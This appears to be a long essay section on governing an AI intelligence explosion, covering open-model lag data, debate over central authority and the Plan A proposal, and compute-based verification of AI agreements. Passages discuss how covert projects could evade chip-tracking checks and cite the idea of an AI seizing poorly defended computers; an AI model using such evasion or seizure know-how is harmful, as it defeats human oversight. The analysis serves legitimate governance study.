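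Even if the findings hold for the largest models, they would still describe what happens inside one model, which a single company can own, copy and switch off. Kim and colleagues could make their model's internal debate stronger or weaker by adjusting one pattern. They take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. A regulator wouldn't need to settle that question, because the model would run in the same data centre either way.

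Large groups of separate agents raise the same problem for the essay. Economists' models of a software explosion already assume a huge population of automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues' estimate of 2 million to 200 million such researchers was for OpenAI's compute alone. Evans and colleagues therefore argue well against Good's idea of a single ultraintelligent machine, but they do not show that an explosion would spread beyond one company.

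History does not show that the gains would be widely shared. Hanson, who doubted that one team would take over, gave the examples of humans, a very social species, displacing chimpanzees and of farmers displacing hunters. In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) treated equality as something engineers would have to build in, by making an AI system raise human intelligence to its own level before each further improvement to itself.

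The essay is more useful on what happens after AI agents are released. Once agents from many companies trade and negotiate with one another, inspecting each developer separately won't show how the agents behave together. Those interactions would need rules even if only one company could run the feedback loop.

### How far followers are behind

The number of organisations that could take part depends on how quickly others catch up with the leader. Open-weight models give the best evidence, because anyone can download and test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on an index of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes a similar comparison with its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI, the British government's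 AI Security Institute, estimate the gap in cybersecurity.

| Ability | Open-weight models | Date of estimate | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Best models since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall | Ergo (Amazon, US) | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
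| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These delays have shown no steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for earlier models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

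The delay also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the delay will grow by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

Followers may be further behind than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers prepare their models for the public tests. Raschka adds that closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. This matters for an intelligence explosion because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

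Several companies are close to the frontier. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, and the scores were uncertain enough that the order could easily have been different. Those from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within ten points of the top. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google close behind.

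That month Moonshot briefly joined them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points, three fewer than Anthropic's best model and two more than the best from OpenAI and Google. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the firm's index. Revisions to the index could explain some of that change, but new closed models also came out in November. On present evidence, three American companies lead and Moonshot is sometimes level with them.

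It is less clear how the followers keep up. They can read published research, hire people from rival companies, or train their own models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation). Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and some observers took this as proof that they had depended on copying. 佘 (2026) disagrees in the commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, because Moonshot then produced K3.1 Pro with the defences in place. Moonshot attributes its progress to original changes in model design. The tighter defences did not stop Moonshot, but they could still have slowed it down.

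Closed companies might also find advantages that are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these companies could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A competitor with few users would have little of this feedback, even if it knew the method.

### The same delay at a higher speed

Three months is a short delay at today's pace of progress. If the leader sped up and the delay stayed the same, the follower would be much further behind in ability. If the leader moved ten times as fast, a three-month delay would leave the follower up to 30 months behind, measured at today's pace.

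The gap reaches that size only after the leader has kept up the tenfold pace for three months. While progress is still accelerating, the gap is smaller. In the earlier model, where the leader reaches ten times today's pace 18 months after fully automating its research, the gap in months of today's progress is

D = T · ln((T − t + d) / (T − t))

where t is the number of months since full automation, d is the follower's delay in months, and T is 20 months, the point at which the formula breaks down. At 18 months, a follower with a three-month delay would be 20 · ln(2.5), or about 18 months, behind. The table gives results for other delays.

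| Leader's pace compared with today | Follower one month behind | Follower three months behind | Follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2×, still accelerating | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 4×, still accelerating | 4 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10×, just reached | 8 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 10×, held for at least six months | 10 months | 30 months | 60 months |

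GPT-4o was released in May 2024, about two and a half years before Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a late-2024 version of GPT-4o a score of 129, while Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Fable 5.2. That 45-point difference is more than five times the average gap between open and closed models in May. A follower that is now almost level could therefore fall as far behind as GPT-4o is today, even if it took no longer to catch up than it does now.

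The calculation assumes that the follower also automates its research and accelerates in the same way a few months later. In its first 18 months, the leader would make as much progress as 46 months at today's pace. If the follower started three months behind and stayed at today's pace, it would then be 31 months behind, rather than the 18 months in the calculation.

Followers might learn to copy faster by using their own AI systems. But if the leader moved at ten times today's pace, they would have to reproduce each advance in about nine days to stay only three months of today's progress behind. They would also need enough chips to run what they copied, and according to Bogaart and colleagues, only about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022.

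The leader could make copying harder by keeping its best models for its own research, as UberTool did with its tools, because outsiders can distill only a model they can query. Followers might still learn the general method from published work or former employees, but they would have to rebuild the system themselves.

Anthropic's experience suggests that withholding a model gains little time at today's pace of AI progress. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattack tools on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai may have had help from a stronger model, because OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 publicly available in April, and AISI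 had found a similarly large jump in that model's cyber abilities.

An explosion could therefore concentrate capability that is now spreading, at least while it lasted. If the leader then reached a limit, a follower three months behind would catch up three months later. But the leader might keep its advantage if it had used those months to take something others couldn't copy. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that many competitors can use the same good design, but that an AI system that seized poorly defended computers could keep other systems off them.

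Even with a large gap, the followers would be far more capable than any company is now. By the time the leader was progressing at ten times today's pace, a follower three months behind would be about 28 months of today's progress beyond where the leader was when it automated its research. A government that mainly feared domination by one company could concentrate on the leader, but one that also feared cyberattacks or engineered viruses would have to deal with the followers too. Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, and if a follower did the same during an explosion, anyone with enough chips could run a system that only the leader had three months before.

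## The argument that no central authority could manage it

The case against central management joins an old argument from economics to newer ones about the pace and spread of AI. It has five premises:

1. Knowledge: to direct AI research well, an authority would need what thousands of researchers know. Much of that knowledge is unwritten, and some of it does not exist until someone does the research.
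2. Foresight: an authority would have to predict the course of AI progress, which experts keep misjudging.
3. Speed: AI would advance faster than an authority could make decisions.
4. Rivalry: no existing body has power over every state and company that could take part.
5. Diffusion: as the technology spreads, the authority has to control more and more developers.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, raised several of these points in July 2026 against AI 2040's *Plan A*. *Plan A*, from the research group AI Futures Project, proposes a US–Chinese deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

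Each premise describes a separate obstacle, so an authority that overcame one would still face the others. But these obstacles are more serious for some degrees of central management than for others.

### What a planner would need to know

The knowledge premise comes from a debate about socialism. Economists had described an imaginary auctioneer who calls out a price for every good and adjusts it until supply equals demand. As Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* recounts, the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed giving the auctioneer's job to a planning board. They thought the board could be as efficient as a market and distribute goods more fairly.

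Friedrich Hayek made what became the classic argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A planning board needs data for its calculations, and Hayek wrote that nobody ever has all the data. The relevant knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of separate people. Much of it is also tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* borrows an example from the urban planner Alain Bertaud. Planners can't know why a household prefers one location to another, because the household reveals its reasons only when it chooses.

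Research is also hard to plan centrally because nobody knows the result of an experiment before running it. In an article for the IMF (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes how the Soviet Union tried to build its own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd. It had plenty of scientists, but officials in Moscow directed all the work. In California, inventors moved between start-ups that were trying many things at once. Soviet planners could run standardised production, but they failed to exploit the computer.

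An authority directing AI research would be in a similar position. It would have to choose which of many thousands of possible experiments should get scarce compute. The researchers best placed to judge often rely on hunches, and the authority would learn whether a rejected experiment was a good one only if someone else ran it.

One reply is that AI companies already plan their research centrally. Managers at a frontier company decide which projects get compute without an internal market to guide them, and the company still advances quickly. But each company plans only for itself, so if one rejects a good idea, a rival may take it up, and the first company can then copy the result. A single authority over all research would have no rivals to correct its mistakes in this way. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against a single planner for everyone than against planning in general.

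### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

People have hoped before that computers would make central planning work. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the Soviet scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network in 1962 to allocate resources without market prices. The plan worried the US government enough that the CIA set up a task force. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", which electronic computers could presumably replace.

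AI has revived the idea of central planning. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have fundamentally changed the situation. The philosophers Robson and Tosi take up Acemoglu's question and quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who believes AI offers the first real alternative to market signals because it can process so much information.

Both suggestions concern processing power, but Hayek's main worry was how planners would gather local knowledge. Frey points out in the IMF article that this was the hard part of planning. Faster computers don't solve that problem, because they can only process the information they receive.

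But AI could also help with the gathering. It can read code, transcribe meetings and question people about their work, which would turn some unwritten knowledge into text. Krier, who agrees with Hayek about planners, expects AI to do much of this. In Krier's essay, everyone has an AI agent that learns their preferences and bargains on their behalf. A family with an asthmatic child could charge diesel trucks for using their street, and a truck's agent would work out whether to pay or take another route. Today such deals cost too much to negotiate, so governments impose a general rule instead.

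Krier wants these agents to make the planner unnecessary, but also writes that they could give governments detailed, immediate feedback on their policies and overcome the ignorance that has long led central authorities to make mistakes. If so, a planner could use them too, and Hayek's argument would be weaker than it was in 1945, even by the account of Krier, who accepts it.

AI research is unusually easy to record, because automated researchers work in text and code. An authority with access to their logs would know much more than Moscow knew about Zelenograd. But if all of the roughly ten trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day were research, reading them would take more than 60 million people working eight hours a day. The authority would need AI systems to do the reading, and the best ones would belong to the companies it was supervising.

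Logs also cover only the experiments that somebody ran. An authority can use them to check whether a company has followed a rule, but they are much less useful for deciding what researchers should try next. AI therefore helps regulators more than it helps planners. During an explosion, each improvement in the planner's tools would also come with much more research to understand.

### Forecasts that fell short

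In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found nearly all of them too cautious. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction in other fields) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

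Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI systems would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

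Earlier software companies were a poor guide to how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* notes that growth at software companies usually levels off a year or two after a product catches on. But OpenAI grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic by around 800%. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026, which would be about an 80-fold increase if sustained for a year.

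Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* offers another explanation, that people underestimated how much money investors would put into AI. It compares this with the Manhattan Project, which many doubted because of its cost. Niels Bohr reportedly said it would require "turning the whole country into a factory". An authority could partly avoid this mistake by tracking spending and chip orders instead of guessing at them.

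An authority that had relied on the consensus of early 2025 would have prepared too late. Most of the errors ran in one direction, so it could now add a safety margin, but 18 months is a short record and the next error might run the other way. It is also hard to identify a better forecaster in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025. Yet the AI Futures Project's members disagree heatedly about how an intelligence explosion would unfold.

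Governments can rely less on forecasts by agreeing beforehand what they will do if certain events occur. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a list of triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Under his proposal, people on all sides would become much more open to a slowdown if enough of the triggers occurred within a set period. People who expect a disaster and people who don't could both accept the deal, because the first group thinks the triggers will occur and the second thinks they never will.

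Mowshowitz, who quotes the proposal, likes it in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it. People have already pressed ahead after several AI developments they once considered obvious warning signs. Buterin's unemployment trigger could also come too late, because economic statistics may lag far behind research inside companies.

### Deciding in time

Democratic governments are slow partly by design. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, told Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". The public wants something and the government responds. During an intelligence explosion, AI could advance as much as it would in years at today's pace while an authority working this way completed a single review.

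Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Mowshowitz recalls that in January 2020 almost nobody expected months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in cash payments, and both soon followed. But governments acted because the virus was already spreading. An authority that waited for comparable proof that AI was dangerous would be dealing with systems that already existed, and perhaps with copies it couldn't reach.

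Rules made in advance answer the speed premise better. If a company may train a more capable system unless the regulator objects within 30 days, a slow regulator loses control. If the company must instead wait for approval, the regulator can take three months to decide without falling behind, because the delay holds up the company too.

Requiring developers to get permission before they start would also delay useful products and safety improvements, and impatient companies and ministers would press the regulator to approve applications without much scrutiny. The regulator would still have to detect developers who went ahead without it. Even so, the speed of AI development, a serious objection to an authority that must respond to each new development, is a weaker objection to one that must approve work in advance.

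### Rivals and newcomers

The US government could impose such a rule on the three American companies at the frontier, but not on China's Moonshot or Z.ai, and the Chinese government could not impose one on OpenAI. Any authority over all of them would need the consent of both governments, and each would worry that the other might cheat.

Even supporters of a deal doubt that it will happen. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3–15% chance, and that their analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman credits them with honesty but objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires.

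One critic Mowshowitz discusses thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would reject an agreement that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz concedes that there may then be no deal both sides would sign. But many peace treaties have contained concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing. The rivalry premise holds today but could weaken quickly, because an agreement between only two governments would cover nearly all the companies near the frontier.

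Diffusion would make any agreement harder to enforce. If each developer independently had a 99% chance of obeying a rule for a year, the chance that all of them obeyed would be 97% with three developers, about 61% with 50, and less than 1% with 500. An authority could improve these odds with inspections and penalties, but it would have to apply them to every developer.

How much a single violation matters depends on the rule. A small company that breaks a speed limit on AI research may still be far behind the leader, but one group that breaks a ban on helping people design viruses could start a pandemic.

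Developing a frontier model also takes far more compute than running one. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that someone without specialised AI chips would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train a single frontier model. Nobody could do that secretly. The number of potential leaders is therefore much smaller than the number of people who can download a finished model, though it could grow if consumer hardware became much more plentiful.

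Plan A would deliberately increase the number of developers at the frontier by publishing research and holding back the leaders so that dozens of companies could catch up. It accepts having more developers to control in order to prevent one company or government from dominating the rest.

### The exchange between Krier and the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project answered each of Krier's nine objections to Plan A in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier dislikes the idea of a large plan drawn up in advance. Government strategies usually keep options open, but Krier considers Plan A a step-by-step guide to something as broad as AI and the economy, and thinks such guides end up resembling the worst forms of central planning. Krier describes "a cadre of elites" deciding which research is permissible, capping the world's compute and robots, and creating profits from the resulting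 scarcity.

Krier objects that this plan settles too much too early and leaves too little room to try things and fail, but does not oppose preparation itself. Krier prefers to let societies muddle through as they usually have, with precautions against a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons. Krier also finds it unimaginative to expect superintelligence to cure cancer yet propose only top-down ways of governing it. Polycentric institutions, in which many bodies share authority and compete, might reduce the need for a single global regime.

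The AI Futures Project replied that its plan has no world planner. American and Chinese regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research, and companies would otherwise find their own ways of making AI safe. The evidence for each ban would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. The group considers the plan already polycentric because more companies would reach the frontier and more countries would have a say. It first listed Krier's phrase "cadre of elites" as a misrepresentation, then removed it from the list but still called it misleading.

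The two sides mean different things by trial and error. Krier wants many people to try different approaches without asking permission. The AI Futures Project wants time to learn from each step before taking the next, and says its plan would provide ten extra years for this. Without a slowdown, it expects developers to have a few months at most to test their safety methods before they hand over to AI systems.

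The arithmetic of the earlier sections supports the AI Futures Project on this point. At today's pace of progress, an authority that needs three months to study a new generation of AI and revise its rules can do so 40 times in a decade. If progress were ten times faster, the authority could revise its rules only four times over the same amount of progress. But more revisions would not restore the variety that Krier values, because if a regulator wrongly banned a promising approach everywhere, nobody could try it and show that the ban was a mistake.

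Krier adds that people learn about AI by building it, and that a pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have left the world knowing much less about AI. The AI Futures Project agrees, and says this is why it would keep developing AI until systems were about as capable as people could still control. One reader who commented on the reply made the fair point that compulsory openness might well give policymakers more room to experiment, but is also a very large change to make at the outset, so Krier could reasonably say that the plan fixes too much in advance.

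They also disagree about whether companies should profit less from inventing algorithms. Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms, and Krier warns that they would then have less reason to invent new ones. The AI Futures Project wants that effect, because an algorithm can't be withdrawn once it has been discovered and is hard to keep secret from covert projects. Hayek's defenders value competition because it produces new knowledge, but the group considers some of that knowledge dangerous.

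Krier's third objection is that governments could abuse their power under Plan A. Krier writes that the worst horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce. Plan A would put network taps in data centres to monitor traffic between computers, and would let governments shut down 90% of training compute. Krier says the plan's inspections are designed to catch people who break the agreement and would do little to stop a government that misused it.

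The AI Futures Project answers that governments already hold much of this power. It says the US government can see what happens in data centres if it wants to, take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, or use export controls to block the release of a model. The public often can't see why the government acts. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see.

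This answer is only partly convincing. Another commenter noted that a government exercising its existing powers uses up political capital and may lose in court. Permanent equipment for monitoring and shutting down data centres would remove some of those obstacles. Publicity could restrain officials, but mainly in countries where people can act on what they learn. Krier doubts that the Chinese state would operate as openly as the plan requires. One of the reply's writers later conceded that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and that this is a real disadvantage if one expects them to behave badly.

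Krier does not want a weak state either. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could give governments enough surveillance power to become despotic, or strengthen private groups so much that the state loses its legitimacy.

Much of the dispute is about how capable AI will become and how soon. Krier doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap or as a single being with drives of its own, and he does not expect the 50% economic growth that the scenario forecasts for 2032. The AI Futures Project says it also expects many different systems and a smooth acceleration, but it expects that acceleration to last only months or years. Buterin would side with the plan's critics if he were sure that AI would remain an ordinary technology, and would be closer to its authors if he were sure that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Since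 he is sure of neither, he favours work that would help in both cases, such as better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.

### Directing research and forbidding dangers

Hayek was writing about how to make the best use of resources. To do that, a planner has to compare each use of a chip or a researcher with all the alternatives, and no planner has the knowledge to do so. A government can forbid one particular use without making that comparison, just as it can outlaw arson without knowing the best use of any building. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that a ban on certain poisonous substances is compatible with competition.

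Krier also accepts some prohibitions. AI agents can agree on a price for diesel fumes, but not for what Krier calls a "recipe for ruin", a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation. Someone who intends to release a pathogen is "not a market participant to be bargained with". Krier says the state must stop such people and set absolute limits on what AI agents may do. Krier and the AI Futures Project therefore agree that governments should forbid some things, but disagree about whether AI research beyond a certain point is one of them.

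A regulator faces the knowledge problem again when a prohibited activity is hard to define. Most people can agree on what counts as releasing a pathogen, but dangerous AI research is harder to identify because the same experiment may make a system both safer and more capable. A regulator who bans a line of research has to guess where it would lead and what researchers will do instead. With enough such bans, the regulator would be choosing the direction of the field, much as a central planner would.

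Some limits avoid this by leaving most choices to others. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of its writers says that all regulation is central planning in a sense, but that Plan A uses cap-and-trade schemes where it can. A government sets a total, and companies buy and sell permits within it. Officials don't need to know which company would make the best use of a permit, because the companies show this by what they will pay. The writer admits that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way. Someone also has to choose the total, and Todd's results suggest that they could easily get it wrong.

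The five premises therefore differ in how far they reach:

| Premise | Detailed direction of research | A simple limit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A strong objection, because the authority must judge which work is worth doing | Weak if the forbidden activity is easy to define, stronger for bans on particular lines of research |
| Foresight | A strong objection, because each choice depends on a prediction | Moderate, because officials may set the limit at the wrong level but can revise it |
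| Speed | A strong objection, because every advance calls for new decisions | Weak if the limit is already in force and developers must wait for permission |
| Rivalry | A strong objection, because rivals can ignore the instructions | Equally strong until the main rivals agree to the same limit |
| Diffusion | A strong objection, because the authority has more developers to direct | Strong wherever a single violator could do great harm |

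The arguments from knowledge, foresight and speed are strong against a government that tries to run AI research in detail during an intelligence explosion. They are much weaker against a few clear limits adopted early. Rivalry and diffusion can defeat even those limits, because a perfectly chosen rule still fails if the wrong developer ignores it. A simple rule is at least easier to inspect, but an authority would need to base enforcement on something that every serious developer depends on and few can obtain in secret.

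## Overseeing AI through its computing hardware

Most proposals for overseeing AI start from the chips it runs on, because every frontier company needs them in large numbers and only a few suppliers can provide them. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, and each can be in only one place at a time. A company's other resources are harder to control, because algorithms are easy to copy, researchers can change employers, and electricity has many other uses.

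Sastry and colleagues made this case early and in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is detectable, because large data centres are conspicuous, and excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell chips. It is also quantifiable, and a few firms dominate its production. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats compute as one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing, since they are likely to rely on it more as their systems become more capable.

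The largest AI computing sites are very hard to miss. Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about 200,000 chips worth $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trend up to 2025 continued, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips and nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A regulator could therefore also enforce a rule through the cloud companies. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of simple calculations a chip can perform each second, according to its specifications, by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. The result reflects the chips' specified performance, which may differ from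 their performance in use.

Hardware oversight works much better for large data centres than for scattered devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Hardware oversight also does little about a finished model that people can download and run.

### Checking what the chips are doing

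Counting chips shows who could develop a powerful AI system, but not who is doing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how one state could check whether another was following rules on AI development. They consider only "large-scale" work, which uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Companies would first declare, in confidence, which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

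1. The company did each declared job as it described.
2. The models, data and code in those jobs meet the agreed rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large jobs.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many sites.

If all four are true, nobody can have used a large amount of compute to break the rules.

For the first check, inspectors could rerun random parts of a training run on computers they trust and compare the results. Rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original run, but a sample can catch widespread false reporting. If a company had misdescribed 5% of a training run, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one false part. Even an honest company's results would match only approximately, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to recognise fabricated records.

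The second check requires tests on models that companies want to keep secret. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's information. Inspectors might then learn only whether the model had passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of test with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as a maximum benchmark score may not capture the danger that worries governments, and verifying compliance would not fix that.

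The third check compares the chip-hours a data centre used with the chip-hours its declared jobs should have taken. If a data centre with 100,000 chips runs at full capacity for 30 days, it uses 72 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs should have taken only 65 million, inspectors have to account for the other 7 million, enough to keep almost 10,000 chips busy all month. But they would have to infer much of this from measurements such as power use. An error of 5% would equal the output of 5,000 chips, which is already large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition. In a data centre with a million chips, the same error would equal the output of 50,000.

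For the fourth check, inspectors could track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and regularly confirm the location and owner of a random sample. Baker and colleagues consider this more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Tracking would be easiest for new chips, which inspectors could register at the factory. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of chips already in use.

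A state that wanted to cheat would try to evade the check least likely to catch it. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation with each of three checks but only a 40% chance with the fourth, their overall chance would be about 40%, and money spent improving any of the first three would be wasted.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent ways to make each check. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

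| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Nvidia, Huawei and Google have developed or announced versions, but these are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs new equipment and analysis methods; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware around the chips |
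| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use and other signs of activity, and trusted computers rerun samples of the work | Inspectors could add sensors to existing data centres, but some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Usable now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Usable now, with uncertain effectiveness |
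| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence with their own agencies | Already in use, but other countries may be unable to check the findings |

If each of the six layers had only a one-in-three chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 91%. The real figure would be lower, because a violator's precautions against one layer might also defeat others.

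The technical layers could take a long time to develop, partly because chips are hard to secure. A hardware flaw is difficult to correct after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid this problem because inspectors can add them to existing chips and both sides can examine the designs. But accurate measurements might require one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

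*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues instead that a field with little time must commit to particular designs rather than pursue every option. That could produce working equipment sooner but leave fewer alternatives if one design failed.

An intelligence explosion would weaken the layers of oversight that are ready now, because they depend on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Any of them might notice a violation and report it. If AI systems did most of the research, a company could develop a new model with far fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect companies would still need some staff to run the organisation and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring companies to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations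 and to report them.

Governments would therefore have little time to build the technical layers once they needed them most. In *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander says that equipment to monitor data centres could be ready in one to two years. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would speed up tenfold in the 17 months after companies fully automated their research. A government that waited until that automation to start building the equipment might finish after those 17 months.

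### How Plan A would account for the world's chips

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China reach the Plan A agreement in 2029. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement depends on each knowing where the other's chips are. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not named as an author, describes three steps.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design these chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, can produce them. The governments would order all these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would station inspectors in the factories.

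Next, the governments would locate the chips already in use. Most are in very large data centres, and investigators could trace many of the rest through the records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. Finally, they would move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other's work.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% unfound. A co-author of the plan, answering a reader's question, gave a figure that seems very different. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

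The plan's supplement on covert projects explains the difference. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the agreement and gave the United States no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5% figure therefore seems close to the pessimistic end of this range, while the 500,000 chips are nearer the optimistic end. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later.

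These percentages refer to the world's chips, but Alexander applies the 98.5% to China's chips, which are far fewer. If China had about 10% of the world's chips in 2029, in line with the share it has received since 2022, it would have 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Estimate of hidden compute | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's compute | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
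| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 14% |
| Alexander's remaining 1.5% | 3 million | 1.5% | 15% |

American inspectors could account for 98.5% of the world's chips and still miss about a seventh of China's. For China, missing even a very small percentage of America's chips would mean missing a large number of them.

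The AI Futures Project still believes that a covert project would be slow. According to Alexander, it calculates that a covert project with even 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. The author who gave the 500,000 figure explained that compute is a major source of progress. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, so the rest of the world would have about 200 times as much research compute as the covert project.

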